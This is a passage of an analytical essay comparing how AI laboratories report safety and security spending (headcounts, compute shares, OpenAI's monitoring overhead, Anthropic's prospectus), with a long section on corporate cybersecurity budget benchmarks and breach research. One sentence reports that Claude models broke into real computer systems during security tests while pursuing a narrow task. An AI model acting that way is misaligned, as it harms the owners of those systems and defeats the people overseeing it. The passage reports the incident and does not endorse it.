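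OpenAI has since accepted some outside checks. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four independent assessors, who will begin with alignment and safeguards. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, may publish unfavourable findings. If Apollo relies on discussions with employees and OpenAI declines to confirm what they said, Apollo may also report that OpenAI declined.

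An assessor with similar rights in 2024 could have published the team's actual share of compute, or at least reported that OpenAI would not confirm it. The assessor would still have had to find out which 20% OpenAI meant before deciding whether it was keeping its promise.

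## What AI laboratories are known to spend

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in 2024, so the reported figure of 1–2% of compute is out of date. More recent figures cover the staff of four laboratories, one week of Anthropic's research compute, the cost of OpenAI's monitoring system, and the engineers whom Anthropic has moved to safety and security work. These figures have different numerators and denominators, so nobody can combine them into a safety budget for any one company.

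### Counting staff from public profiles

In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson asked the leading laboratories how many people they had working on safety. They declined to say, so her column in Mint used an estimate from Glass.ai. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or at most 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

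Glass.ai used LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources to identify people who seemed to do safety-related work. This work included aligning models with human values, keeping AI tools secure, and preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis. The count covers AI safety and some security work, but it is unclear whether engineers who protect the office network are included.

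Some of the likely errors make the number too high. Glass.ai deliberately searched broadly and included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff", as well as the bug bounty participants. But the search would also miss anyone with no public profile or an uninformative one, which would make the number too low. Security staff may be especially easy to miss, because someone who guards model weights has good reason not to advertise it.

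Safety staff would be a small minority even if the count were badly wrong. Their share would be 2.5% if a quarter of the 373 were wrongly included, and 6.8% if Glass.ai had missed as many people as it found. To make up a third of employees, safety staff would have to be almost ten times as numerous as Glass.ai found. The count is much less useful for ranking the four companies, because a few dozen misclassified people could change the order.

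OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, and xAI did not reply. Their main objection is that safety work is spread across many teams. If 2,000 engineers outside the safety teams spent one day a week on safety, they would do the work of 400 full-time people, which would raise the share from 3.4% to 7%. If only 200 engineers did so, the share would be 3.8%. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

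Anthropic also said that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, which would mean that Glass.ai had missed full-time safety staff as well. The companies again declined to give their own figures, which could have settled the matter. Olson takes their silence as a sign that safety might not be the priority they claim. That is possible, but the laboratories are secretive about most of their work, and publishing a number would commit them to a definition that critics could attack.

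Measuring against all 11,000 employees also lowers the share, because that total includes people in sales, law and finance. If 4,000 of the employees were researchers and engineers, including all 373 safety staff, safety would make up 9% of technical staff.

Headcount is a poor measure of what a team achieves. Olson notes that one person wrote most of the constitution that describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, and she treats this as a sign of thin investment. But she also mentions that a core team of about a dozen people, or about 0.3% of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 staff, did most of the work on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize.

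AI agents make headcounts even less informative. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory with 4,000 staff had 136 people (3.4%) in safety and the same ratio of agent to human workdays. Agents would put in 12,400 workdays for every 4,000 by people. Safety would get 0.8% of all workdays if no agents worked on it and 8.4% if a tenth of them did, but its share of employees would be 3.4% in both cases. An agent's workday is probably not worth the same as a person's, but a laboratory with this many agents can change its priorities a great deal without reassigning any employees.

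### One week of compute at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. This is a better estimate of the share spent on safety than any headcount, because the company used its own records and stated how it counted work that was only partly about safety. Its rule for such work was strict, so the true share is probably higher.

A single week may also be unrepresentative, and this one came before Anthropic changed its practices. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, describes the changes that followed. The company attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, including the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit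 of a narrow task. Safety's share of compute may well have risen since July.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. "Efforts" could include salaries, lobbying and publications as well as compute, so the statement is consistent with the 6%, but it can't be checked against that figure because he gives no total.

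Even if safety work receives a constant share of compute, it may account for a shrinking share of progress. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Anthropic warns investors that using AI in its own research may make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work. The Associated Press reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought AI itself was much of the reason.

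Suppose safety research gets 6 units of compute and capabilities research gets 94. If AI tools double the output per unit of capabilities research but raise that of safety research by only 50%, capabilities output rises to 188 and safety output to 9. Safety's share of the output falls from 6% to 4.6%, although its share of the compute stays the same. Anthropic has published nothing that shows whether safety research benefits less from AI tools, but its warning suggests that it considers this possible.

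### What OpenAI's 20% covers

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used by the company's new monitoring system at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions.

To convert this 20% into a share of all compute, one needs two more numbers:

monitoring as a share of all compute = 20% × share of inference that OpenAI monitors × inference as a share of all compute

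If OpenAI monitors 30% of its inference, and inference is half of its compute, monitoring uses 20% × 30% × 50%, or 3%, of its total compute. If it monitors 60%, the share is 6%. OpenAI could therefore double its spending on monitoring while the published ratio stayed at 20%.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* interprets the figure as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. This would be slightly wrong even for a cluster that did nothing but monitored inference. For every 100 units of such work the cluster would need another 20 for monitoring, and 20 out of 120 is a sixth. For a cluster that also trains models, the share is lower. In reinforcement learning, a model first attempts a task many times, which is inference, and the computers then adjust its weights, which is not.

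OpenAI requires the monitoring when a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. In August, it extended the requirement to all inference with tools for Astra, a more capable model that it had not yet released. Neither rule covers an older model chatting with a customer. A company spokesperson said that the cost reflects internal research and that customers will not pay for it, according to The Next Web.

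The ratio also depends on how the models behave. Simple detectors run at every token (a word or part of a word) that a model produces, but the automated investigators, which use far more compute, run only when a detector raises an alarm, so monitoring uses less compute when there are fewer alarms. A fall from 20% to 10% could therefore mean that the models had become better behaved, that OpenAI had made the detectors less sensitive, or that it had found a more efficient method. OpenAI notes that the cost varies substantially between workloads.

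Besides monitoring, OpenAI describes two other safeguards, alignment and security, but gives no figures for either. It reports that stricter security in its research environments has "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release.

Such a pause can raise safety's share of compute without any more safety work being done. OpenAI stopped many research workloads until it could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment work first. Suppose safety normally uses 6 of 100 units of research compute. If the company pauses 40 units of other research, safety still uses 6 units, but its share rises to 10%. The change in priorities is real, at least for a few weeks, but a reader who saw only the percentages might think the company had expanded its safety research by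 two thirds.

### Engineers who changed teams

Anthropic has described its recent staff changes by the number of people moved, which is less informative than the size of the teams they joined. Mathur reports that the company first moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. In November it began moving more than 100 additional people, including some senior technical leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes this second group as technical employees too.

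The percentage increase depends on how many people already did such work. Suppose the two moves together add 150 people. If Anthropic had only the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found, the total would more than double to 269. If the company is right that 119 is much too low, and the true number was 600, the total would rise by a quarter to 750. At a company of 4,000 people, these totals would be about 7% and 19% of staff.

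Moving someone from capabilities to safety shifts the balance between the two more than hiring someone new for safety. If 1,000 people worked on capabilities and 119 on safety, there were 8.4 capabilities staff for every person in safety. Hiring 150 people for safety would lower the ratio to 3.7. Moving 150 people from capabilities would lower it to 3.2, because the capabilities teams would also shrink. The real difference is probably larger, since senior leaders are harder to replace than the average engineer.

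How long people stay also matters. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January, although the Associated Press reports that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with progress on safety. If 100 engineers worked on safeguards for two months and then returned to their old teams, they would contribute about 17 person-years of work in total, compared with 100 person-years every year if they stayed permanently.

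Anthropic groups the transfers under alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards without saying how many people went into security. The numbers therefore can't be used to check whether 5–10% of its employees work in security, as the company once expected in its policy. Anthropic also reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that count doesn't establish how many people work on security. AI models can now find such flaws in large numbers, so a few engineers with enough compute may have fixed most of them.

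The transfers are also cheap compared with the company's other costs. Even if 100 engineers each cost $1 million a year, their $100 million total would be about 0.6% of Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure at its early 2026 rate. A laboratory can therefore greatly enlarge its safety staff with almost no visible effect on its total spending.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its finances on 26 October 2026, before its initial public offering. The accounts give outsiders much better denominators than before, but the obvious totals are easy to misuse.

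Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* attributes $72.4 billion of that loss to a change in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. Anthropic did not spend this money, and most of the charge came from the rise in the company's own value. Adding the full loss to revenue gives $97 billion, which therefore overstates what the company spent.

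The operating loss was $693 million, so running the business cost about $17 billion. If Anthropic's safety budget were $340 million, it would be 2% of that $17 billion but 0.35% of the $97 billion total. Using the larger figure would make the share spent on safety look almost six times smaller.

Compute and infrastructure made up $8.95 billion of the $17 billion. This presumably includes compute for safety research as well as for training models and serving customers, while safety researchers' salaries are in the other $8 billion or so.

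The July figure allows a rough estimate of spending on compute for safety research. If a quarter of the $8.95 billion went to research, and 6% of that went to safety, safety research used about $130 million of compute in six months. If three quarters went to research, it used about $400 million. This range is 1.5% to 4.5% of spending on compute, or 0.8% to 2.5% of revenue. The estimate assumes that the week in July was typical of the preceding half-year. It leaves out salaries, security and the monitoring of products, so total spending on safety and security must have been higher.

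Anthropic may describe its safety costs differently to different readers. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety in its prospectus. Amodei, its chief executive, writes in the second essay, published after the share sale, that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Investors tend to dislike such sacrifices and the public tends to admire them, so the company has a reason to mention them more in the essays than in the prospectus.

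The two accounts could both be true. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic also discloses in the prospectus that it delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns. But financial statements don't record sales that a company chose not to make, so shareholders and critics have to take Amodei's word for how much Anthropic gave up.

### Safety's share of published research

Before any laboratory released compute figures, people often measured safety research by counting papers. Semafor reported in April 2024 that about 2% of AI research concerned safety, according to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. The share was 5% for American authors, who published 172,621 AI papers between 2017 and 2021, and 1% for Chinese authors.

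The Georgetown researchers searched a database of 260 million scholarly articles for papers that experts "would consider highly relevant" to AI safety. They chose a broad definition that went beyond existential risks, so a narrower one would have given a share below 2%. Their parent organisation had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. The broad definition raised the share, which is evidence against any suspicion that they wanted a small number.

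The number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. The total number of AI papers also grew, so safety's share of them must have grown more slowly.

A share of papers is a very weak guide to spending. A short paper on bias counts as much as one based on months of experiments with a large model, and research that a company keeps to itself doesn't count at all. The Georgetown study included Google and Microsoft among the major contributors, but not OpenAI. Semafor notes that large technology companies began publishing less after ChatGPT became popular. The 2% is best read as describing the research field before 2023, when universities and corporate laboratories still published most of what they did.

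### Which figures can be compared

The table lists the figures by the date of the data. The "source" is whoever produced the number.

| Organisation | Date | Numerator | Denominator | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers worldwide | 2017–2022 | Safety papers | AI papers | About 2% | Georgetown, in Semafor |
| OpenAI | 2023–2024 | Compute of the Superalignment team | Company's compute | 1–2% | Four unnamed people, in The New Yorker |
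| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | March 2026 | 373 safety staff, some of them in security | More than 11,000 employees | At most 3.4% | Glass.ai, in Mint |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | 119 safety staff | None | 119 people | Glass.ai, in Mint |
| Anthropic | One week of July 2026 | Compute for safety research | Research compute | About 6% | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Compute for monitoring | Inference compute under monitoring | Roughly 20% | OpenAI |
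| Anthropic | By November 2026 | Staff moved to safety and security | None | Dozens, then more than 100 | Anthropic, in Mathur |

The safest comparisons are between figures produced in the same way at different times. If Glass.ai repeated its search in 2027 and found 800 people among 12,000 employees, its errors would probably be similar in both years, so most of the increase would be real. Anthropic's compute could likewise be compared with another week's under the same rule for mixed work, provided that neither week included an unusual pause or unusually large training run.

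Comparing the two companies' compute is much more likely to mislead. Anthropic's 6% is the share of its research compute used for all safety research, while OpenAI's 1–2% is the share of its total compute used by one team. If research used half of Anthropic's compute, its 6% would be 3% of the total. Other teams at OpenAI also worked on safety, and together they could easily have used enough compute to close the gap.

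Anthropic's 6% can reasonably be compared with the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues propose, because the denominators are similar, though a research budget also includes salaries. Anthropic would reach a third without changing its research only if another 27% of its research compute had gone to safety work that it had counted as capabilities. The strict rule for mixed projects probably causes some safety work to be counted that way, but hardly that much.

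OpenAI's 20% can't be compared with the one-third proposal until the company publishes how much of its compute it monitors. Even then, the resulting figure would cover only monitoring, and OpenAI would still have to add what it spends on alignment research and testing.

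## How the figures are used to argue for money

Companies outside AI can choose from many security benchmarks, so a CISO and a finance chief can each find one that supports their case. Suppose a retailer spends $8 million of its $100 million IT budget on security, and the CISO wants $10 million for next year.

### Where the amount comes from

The CISO's draft will probably start from last year's $8 million. Gallaher, Rowe and colleagues (2006), in *Economic Analysis of Cyber Security*, interviewed 36 American organisations in 2005, including financial firms, health care providers, manufacturers, universities and small businesses. Slightly more than a third said last year's budget was the main factor in setting the current one. When budgets changed, regulation seemed to be the main reason.

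Few of the organisations set their budget by weighing costs against benefits. Most claimed to calculate the return on security investments, but few could give details. None gave an example where it had estimated both the probability of an attack and the damage it would cause.

Gallaher and colleagues also asked what motivated each organisation's security strategy. On average, regulation accounted for 30% of the motivation, the knowledge of IT staff for 19%, clients' demands for 16%, audits for 12%, events in the news for 8% and the organisation's own breaches for 7%. Peers' spending was not a separate category, and "other" received less than 2%. Peers may still have had an indirect influence, for example through IT staff who knew what other companies were doing.

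For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, most of them CISOs at large organisations. IBM sponsored the study and found most of the participants, and Moore and colleagues call their findings exploratory. They asked the executives to rank their three main ways of deciding which threats to deal with first. The two most common answers were industry best practices and frameworks (structured methods for scoring a company's risks and finding gaps in its defences), followed by past attacks on the executive's own company. "What peers are doing" seems to have come last of ten options, behind gut feeling.

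That question was about the order of priorities, not the size of the budget, so neither study establishes how often a peer average decides the amount. Both studies are also at least ten years old. IANS reports that spending ratios now come up often in budget discussions, but that doesn't show that they decide the amount. Most companies probably arrive at an amount in some other way and use peer figures to support or attack it.

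Peers seem to have more influence on what companies buy. The executives in the 2015 interviews most often named feedback from peers as the most valuable information for choosing between security products. This makes sense because a peer who has used a product for a year knows whether it works, which can't be learned from the peer's budget share.

Among the executives, 46% thought their own organisation spent about the right amount, but only 7% thought so of their peers, and 64% said their peers spent too little. Another 29% said their peers spent money in the wrong areas, although the survey did not offer that answer. The executives were probably somewhat biased in favour of their own organisations. But if the 64% are right, the average share is too low, and a CISO who asks for it is asking for too little.

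### Wording the request

The retailer's CISO could present the extra $2 million as protection for customers' card details, as the price of avoiding a breach, or as a step towards the IANS average of 10.9%. In *Framing Information Security Budget Requests to Influence Investment Decisions*, Beebe, Young and Chang (2014) tested whether the choice of words matters, using 44 participants who had set or influenced security budgets.

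The respondents read about a company that expected to lose $600,000 of assets unless it invested in security. Twenty of them chose between a programme that would certainly save $200,000 and one that had a one-in-three chance of saving everything. The other 24 chose between certainly losing $400,000 and a one-in-three chance of losing nothing. The two pairs of options differed only in wording, yet 70% of those who read about savings chose the certain outcome, compared with 17% of those who read about losses.

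Beebe and colleagues conclude that warnings about losses may make executives more willing to gamble, and therefore less willing to pay for security. They suggest that CISOs talk about what the money will protect. Their experiment supports the claim about gambling better than the claim about paying, because participants chose between two security programmes with no prices and could not refuse to spend. They also admit that real budgeting is much more complex than their scenario.

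"We spend less than our peers" is also a negative framing, but the experiment included no peer comparisons, so it can't show whether such comparisons have the same effect. George Mason University's *Data Security and Cognition* (2021) summarises research by Menon and Siponen, who argue that whether executives adopt a security proposal depends partly on whether they respond to emotional or rational appeals.

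The CISOs whom Moore and colleagues interviewed had several ways to ask for money without mentioning peers. Many used a framework to show senior managers the company's current risk and the cost of reducing it. One government CISO, who normally had to plan purchases three years ahead, looked for weaknesses in his agency's systems and demonstrated them to senior managers. Several executives said that citing legal obligations was the most reliable way to get a project funded, but it was also the main argument available to three of the four who said their managers did not support them. Those managers probably paid for little beyond what the law required.

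### Choosing the comparison group

If the CISO does cite peers, somebody has to decide which companies count as peers. Suppose nine similar retailers give security 4%, 5%, 6%, 7%, 8%, 9%, 10%, 12% and 14% of their IT budgets. The median is 8%, the same share the CISO's company spends. If the CISO leaves out the two lowest spenders, perhaps because they have no online shops, the median rises to 9%. If the finance chief leaves out the two highest, perhaps because they also run a bank, it falls to 7%. Both groups contain seven real competitors, but matching their medians would lead to budgets $2 million apart.

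Research on executive pay shows that companies choose comparison groups in this way. Boards often justify a chief executive's pay by comparing it with pay at a group of peer companies, and since 2006 American rules have required listed companies to disclose the group. *Inside the Black Box* (Faulkender and Yang, 2010) found that, after allowing for industry, size and several other factors, companies appeared to select peers with highly paid chief executives to justify what they paid their own. An earlier version of the paper covered 373 companies in the S&P 500 and 235 medium-sized ones. In that sample, median pay in the chosen group explained a chief executive's pay better than median pay at companies of the same industry and size did.

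Faulkender told the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2009) that the gaming of peer selection "could be much more egregious", since companies also took care to choose peers of similar size. Some boards may have had a better reason for choosing peers with highly paid chief executives, such as wanting to keep an unusually able chief executive whom a rival might hire.

Faulkender and Yang (2012), in *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?*, found that the practice continued after the 2006 disclosure rule and intensified at some companies, including those with large or busy boards. So a rule that made CISOs name their comparison group might not change which group they choose, though it would help careful readers.

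Few people in a boardroom gain from paying the chief executive less, but a finance chief has good reason to look for peers with small security budgets. The bias in security budget comparisons could therefore go either way, depending on who prepares them.

Faulkender and Yang also found a stronger effect in smaller peer groups, which the arithmetic helps to explain. In a group of five companies at 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 14%, leaving out the two lowest raises the median from 8% to 10%, twice as much as in the group of nine. An AI laboratory has few close peers, so excluding one or two of them could change its benchmark a great deal.

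### The finance chief's reply

The retailer's finance chief can use a benchmark to cap the request. If the CISO cites the IANS average of 10.9%, the finance chief can cite RH-ISAC's 5.8% for retail and hospitality, which would cut the budget from $8 million to $5.8 million. They can also cite competing figures for budget growth. In Forrester's *Security Planning 2026*, 55% of security technology decision-makers expected their budgets to grow by at least 5% in the coming year, but the median CISO in the IANS survey had no increase in 2025.

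A finance chief may also object for reasons that benchmarks don't address. Of the executives in the 2015 interviews, 40% had met some resistance to their budget requests, often because senior managers agreed with the projects but doubted that the security team could carry out so many. Hiring was a large part of the problem. One CISO lost a candidate to an employer who offered $30,000 more, and another had three positions open for months. If the retailer's CISO wants the extra $2 million for ten engineers but can't find them, figures on competitors' spending won't help justify the request.

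Cottone (2026) writes in *How to Request Security Budget from Your CFO and Exec Teams* that security leaders often begin with controls and technical severity, while finance executives look at revenue, predictability and costs, and that requests can stall when nobody connects the two. This is practitioners' advice and not a study, but it helps explain the appeal of benchmarks, since a finance chief already knows how to read a percentage of revenue.

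A falling benchmark gives the finance chief another argument for cutting security spending. Suppose a company had an IT budget of $100 million in 2024 and spent 11.9% of it on security, matching the IANS average. If its IT budget stayed the same in 2025, it would have to cut security spending by $1 million, or about 8%, to match the new average of 10.9%, only because other companies had spent more on IT.

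### When everyone aims for the middle

Like the Korean minimum shares, benchmarks can raise spending if low spenders catch up and high spenders don't cut back. The size of the increase depends on the exact rule. Suppose five companies spend 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12% of their IT budgets on security, and none ever reduces its share.

| What companies below the benchmark do each year | Benchmark at the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
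|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise to the median | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Rise to the mean | 8% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| Rise to 10% above the median | 8% | 8.8% | 9.7% | 10.6% |

If companies below the median raise their spending to match it, the median does not change. If they aim for the mean instead, the mean keeps rising until it approaches 12%, the share of the highest spender. If companies aim for slightly above the median, there is no upper limit, and after five years even the company that began at 12% would have to spend more to keep up. These increases can all happen without any change in the threat.

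The same mechanism can also lower spending. If companies above the median cut their spending shares to match it while the others keep theirs unchanged, the mean falls, and a finance chief who uses the mean as a benchmark will ask for further cuts.

The IANS survey does not show a steady rise of this kind, since security's share of the IT budget fell in 2025. Finance chiefs and other demands on that budget presumably hold spending back. Such a rise is more plausible where nobody involved in setting the figure wants it lower, as with executive pay.

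### What the board can learn from an average

The retailer's board must now decide between $8 million and $10 million. Istari's *Beyond the firewall* (2026), based on interviews with CISOs, directors, regulators and others, describes cybersecurity as a core governance priority for boards. Yet many directors know little about it. In *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, most of the expert participants said boards without expertise often ask superficial questions such as "How are we doing?". Some boards also rely heavily on the CISO to teach them about security, including how to oversee it.

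Comparing the company's spending with an industry average gives the board an easy answer to "How are we doing?", but the board has no independent check on that answer if the CISO chose the comparison group and also taught the directors how to read it. This is a reasonable worry because, in the pay research, companies chose flattering peers more often where directors were busy or the chief executive chaired the board.

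Publishers of benchmarks encourage CISOs to use them to argue for larger budgets. IANS promises that its 2025 report will help security leaders justify requests and "advocate for realistic, strategic budget increases". IANS doesn't suggest using the same data to accept a smaller budget. Forrester's guide has benchmarks for how companies divide their budgets, including another research firm's projection that organisations would spend 40% of their security budgets on software in 2025. A company that spends 30% may need more software, or it may have bought less because its staff can already do the work.

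Gartner (2016) was much more sceptical of such comparisons. It found that security spending averaged 5.6% of IT spending, with a range from about 1% to 13%. Rob McMillan, its research director, warned that a company could match its peers and still be "spending on the wrong things and be extremely vulnerable". Gartner added that the lowest-spending fifth of organisations included both insecure ones that spent too little and secure ones that spent little because they had simplified their systems and removed weaknesses.

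Gartner also pointed out that many organisations don't know what they spend on security. Network equipment may have security features built in, the budget for office computers may pay for antivirus software, and the human resources department may pay for training. If the retailer spends another $3 million in these ways, its security spending already equals 11% of its IT budget, and the CISO's comparison with the IANS average no longer holds. This doesn't help the finance chief much either, because the companies in the average have hidden spending too.

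Despite these warnings, Gartner advised companies to put 4–7% of their IT budgets under the CISO's control, with the lower end for mature systems and the higher end for exposed ones. The press release contains no calculation for the range, whose midpoint of 5.5% is almost the same as the survey average. Gartner's advice is still better than "match your peers" because it bases the share on the state of the company's systems. It also implies that a high share can be a sign of weakness.

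A board doesn't need a peer figure to approve a large request. One CISO at a financial firm told Moore and colleagues that he deliberately avoided forums for CISOs so that other people's thinking would not limit his own at the start. He worked out the stages of an attack and which defences would interrupt each one. He and the firm's chief information officer then explained the plan to the chief executive and got funding for three years. The timing was good, since well-publicised breaches had made many companies eager to spend, and one success is weak evidence. But the chief executive could see from the plan what the money would buy, which an industry average can't show.

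### Blame and the review after a breach

According to Gartner, clients compared their spending with that of similar companies partly to judge whether they were practising "due diligence", the care a responsible company would take. A board can show an average budget to a regulator, an insurer or a court more easily than it can explain its defences, so directors have a reason to stay close to the average even when they doubt that it suits the company. If the retailer suffers a breach while spending 4%, critics will probably blame its budget, whereas at 10.9% the directors could say that they spent what others do.

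The efficient companies in Gartner's lowest-spending fifth have the strongest incentive to buy products they don't need. They could avoid blame by raising their spending share this way, but the purchases wouldn't make them safer.

An average security budget is a poor defence against an informed investigator, who will ask whether the company had fixed known weaknesses and restricted access to its data. But outsiders often have little information besides budget figures, as in the dispute over Lotte Card's budget share. Nobody could tell from either side's figure whether more money would have stopped the hackers.

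After a breach, benchmarks can have almost no bearing on how much a company spends. Moore and colleagues describe a large retailer whose senior managers were prepared to invest substantially after a widely reported breach. They hired a new CISO to bring "planning and science into where to spend" and to advise on how quickly the company could expand its defences. He won their confidence with a framework adapted from published security standards. The managers needed to know what to do first and how much work the team could handle, and a survey average would not have helped with either question.

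### The same arguments at AI laboratories

Little is publicly known about how AI laboratories divide compute between teams. When OpenAI's managers refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute, the team could point to the company's promise of compute but had no industry average to cite. It is unclear whether any AI laboratory has used an outside benchmark to set its safety or security budget.

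If laboratories start comparing their figures, one laboratory's strict definition of safety could help a rival's finance chief hold spending down. A rival that devotes 4% of its research compute to safety by Anthropic's definition could also count its instruction training as safety, report 10%, and tell its safety team that it is already ahead of Anthropic's 6%.

Laboratories can also defend their spending with totals, which need no comparison group. The hypothetical laboratory from earlier could announce that it spends $200 million a year on security and employs 240 security staff. Both numbers sound large, but a critic could answer that the money is 1% of revenue. Suppose the laboratory's revenue then doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion while its security budget rises to $250 million. It could truthfully announce a 25% increase, although security's share of revenue would have fallen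 from 1% to about 0.6%.

Neither the falling share nor the 25% increase would show whether the laboratory was spending enough. Journalists who receive such a total should ask for the previous year's total, the denominator used to calculate the share, and a list of what the laboratory counted. They could then at least tell whether it had expanded its security work or relabelled existing work.

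## Whether spending more goes with fewer failures

The retailer's board could choose between budgets of $8 million and $10 million if it knew that companies spending 10% of their IT budgets on security have fewer breaches than companies spending 8%. The main studies of security investment and breaches don't test this. Most count the security products or measures an organisation has, and none compares breaches with the share of the IT budget that an individual organisation spends on security.

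### Why a simple comparison misleads

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed survey data from 993 Israeli firms. Each additional security measure was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident over a year, even after they allowed for firm size and industry.

Many firms buy security after an attack, so this finding doesn't mean that they would be safer without their firewalls. If hackers break into one of two identical shops in March and its owner then buys five security products, a survey in December will find more security at the shop that was breached.

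Attackers also target some firms more than others. More than 80% of large Israeli firms that were in high-risk industries and had a significant internet presence had dealt with an incident in the past year, compared with 20% of small firms with low revenue and little internet presence. Large firms can also afford more security, so a comparison that ignores size makes security look harmful.

Better security also finds more breaches. Suppose a hospital suffers ten breaches a year and notices one. After it buys a monitoring system, it suffers five a year and notices four. The true number has halved, but the hospital's record shows four times as many.

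Losses are harder to study than breaches because a few are far larger than the rest. Leach (2022) found that malicious attacks in the United States tend to cost less than other cyber incidents, except among the most expensive ones. Suppose 50 companies spend a lot on security and 50 spend little, and all but one lose $100,000. The other company loses $100 million. Its group, whichever that is, will average about $2.1 million in losses, 21 times the other group's average, because of one company's bad luck.

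### Hospitals that bought security for show

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and matched them with 938 reported breaches. It measured investment by counting up to ten security technologies at each hospital, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners. Each technology counted equally, whether the hospital used it everywhere or not at all.

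Researchers expected hospitals with more security technologies to have fewer breaches but found the opposite. At the start of the study period, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach. To explain this, they proposed that some hospitals buy security technologies mainly to satisfy regulators and the public, without training staff or making the technologies part of daily work.

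Nobody can directly observe which of thousands of hospitals are "symbolic" adopters of technology and which are "substantive" ones, so Angst and colleagues used a statistical model to sort them by how their risk of a breach changed over time. Among symbolic adopters, risk grew faster at hospitals with more technologies. Among substantive adopters, it levelled off after 2006 but did not fall. Small, old, for-profit and religious hospitals tended to be symbolic, while teaching hospitals tended to be substantive, contrary to what the researchers had predicted.

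The labels are an interpretation. The model used breach records to form the groups, so a hospital with a worsening record was likely to be placed in the symbolic group whatever its reasons for buying security. If the model is roughly right, the symbolic group must also be small, at most about one hospital in twenty. Its estimated risk of a breach in 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, yet only 121 of 5,882 hospitals reported a breach that year.

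The positive link across all hospitals may partly come from how the researchers counted breaches. When a chain had a breach, they recorded one for every hospital it owned, so a breach at a chain of 100 hospitals became 100 breaches. If large chains also owned more security technology, this counting method alone would make technology and breaches rise together. The researchers also checked whether breaches were leading hospitals to buy technology, by comparing technologies in one year with breaches in later years and the reverse. The results hardly changed, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't account for the effects of size and detection.

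### Before or after a breach

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) separated security that hospitals bought before a breach from security they bought afterwards. The sample was 2,386 American hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*

One version of the analysis approximates budgets by multiplying typical prices from industry reports, such as $90 per user for three years of antivirus software and about $355 for intrusion detection, by the size of the organisation. These estimates leave out discounts and most of the salaries of the people who run the systems.

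On this scale, each additional unit of investment before a breach went with a failure rate about 4% lower, while investment after a breach went with almost no change. This contrast is uncertain, because the gap between the two estimates is only about 1.7 standard errors, assuming the estimates are independent. Hospitals that invest after a breach may also be the ones that attackers find easiest to enter. Kwon and Johnson corrected for this self-selection, but no correction can be complete without data on everything that makes a hospital vulnerable.

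Legal pressure weakened the benefit of early investment from about 4% per unit to 1%. This suggests that money spent under legal pressure buys less protection than money spent voluntarily. A hospital that buys security to satisfy an inspector may well choose what the inspector asks about rather than what the hospital lacks. The result is not an argument against regulation, because in the same model legal pressure by itself went with a much lower failure rate. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) had already found in a study of 243 hospitals that compliance did not affect actual security at those with mature security operations.

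### A substitute for an experiment

The best test of whether security works would be to give it to randomly chosen firms. Gandal and colleagues approximated this with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects incidents only by changing how much security a firm has. They used a firm's response to guidance that Israel's cyber directorate had published in June 2017, well before the survey.

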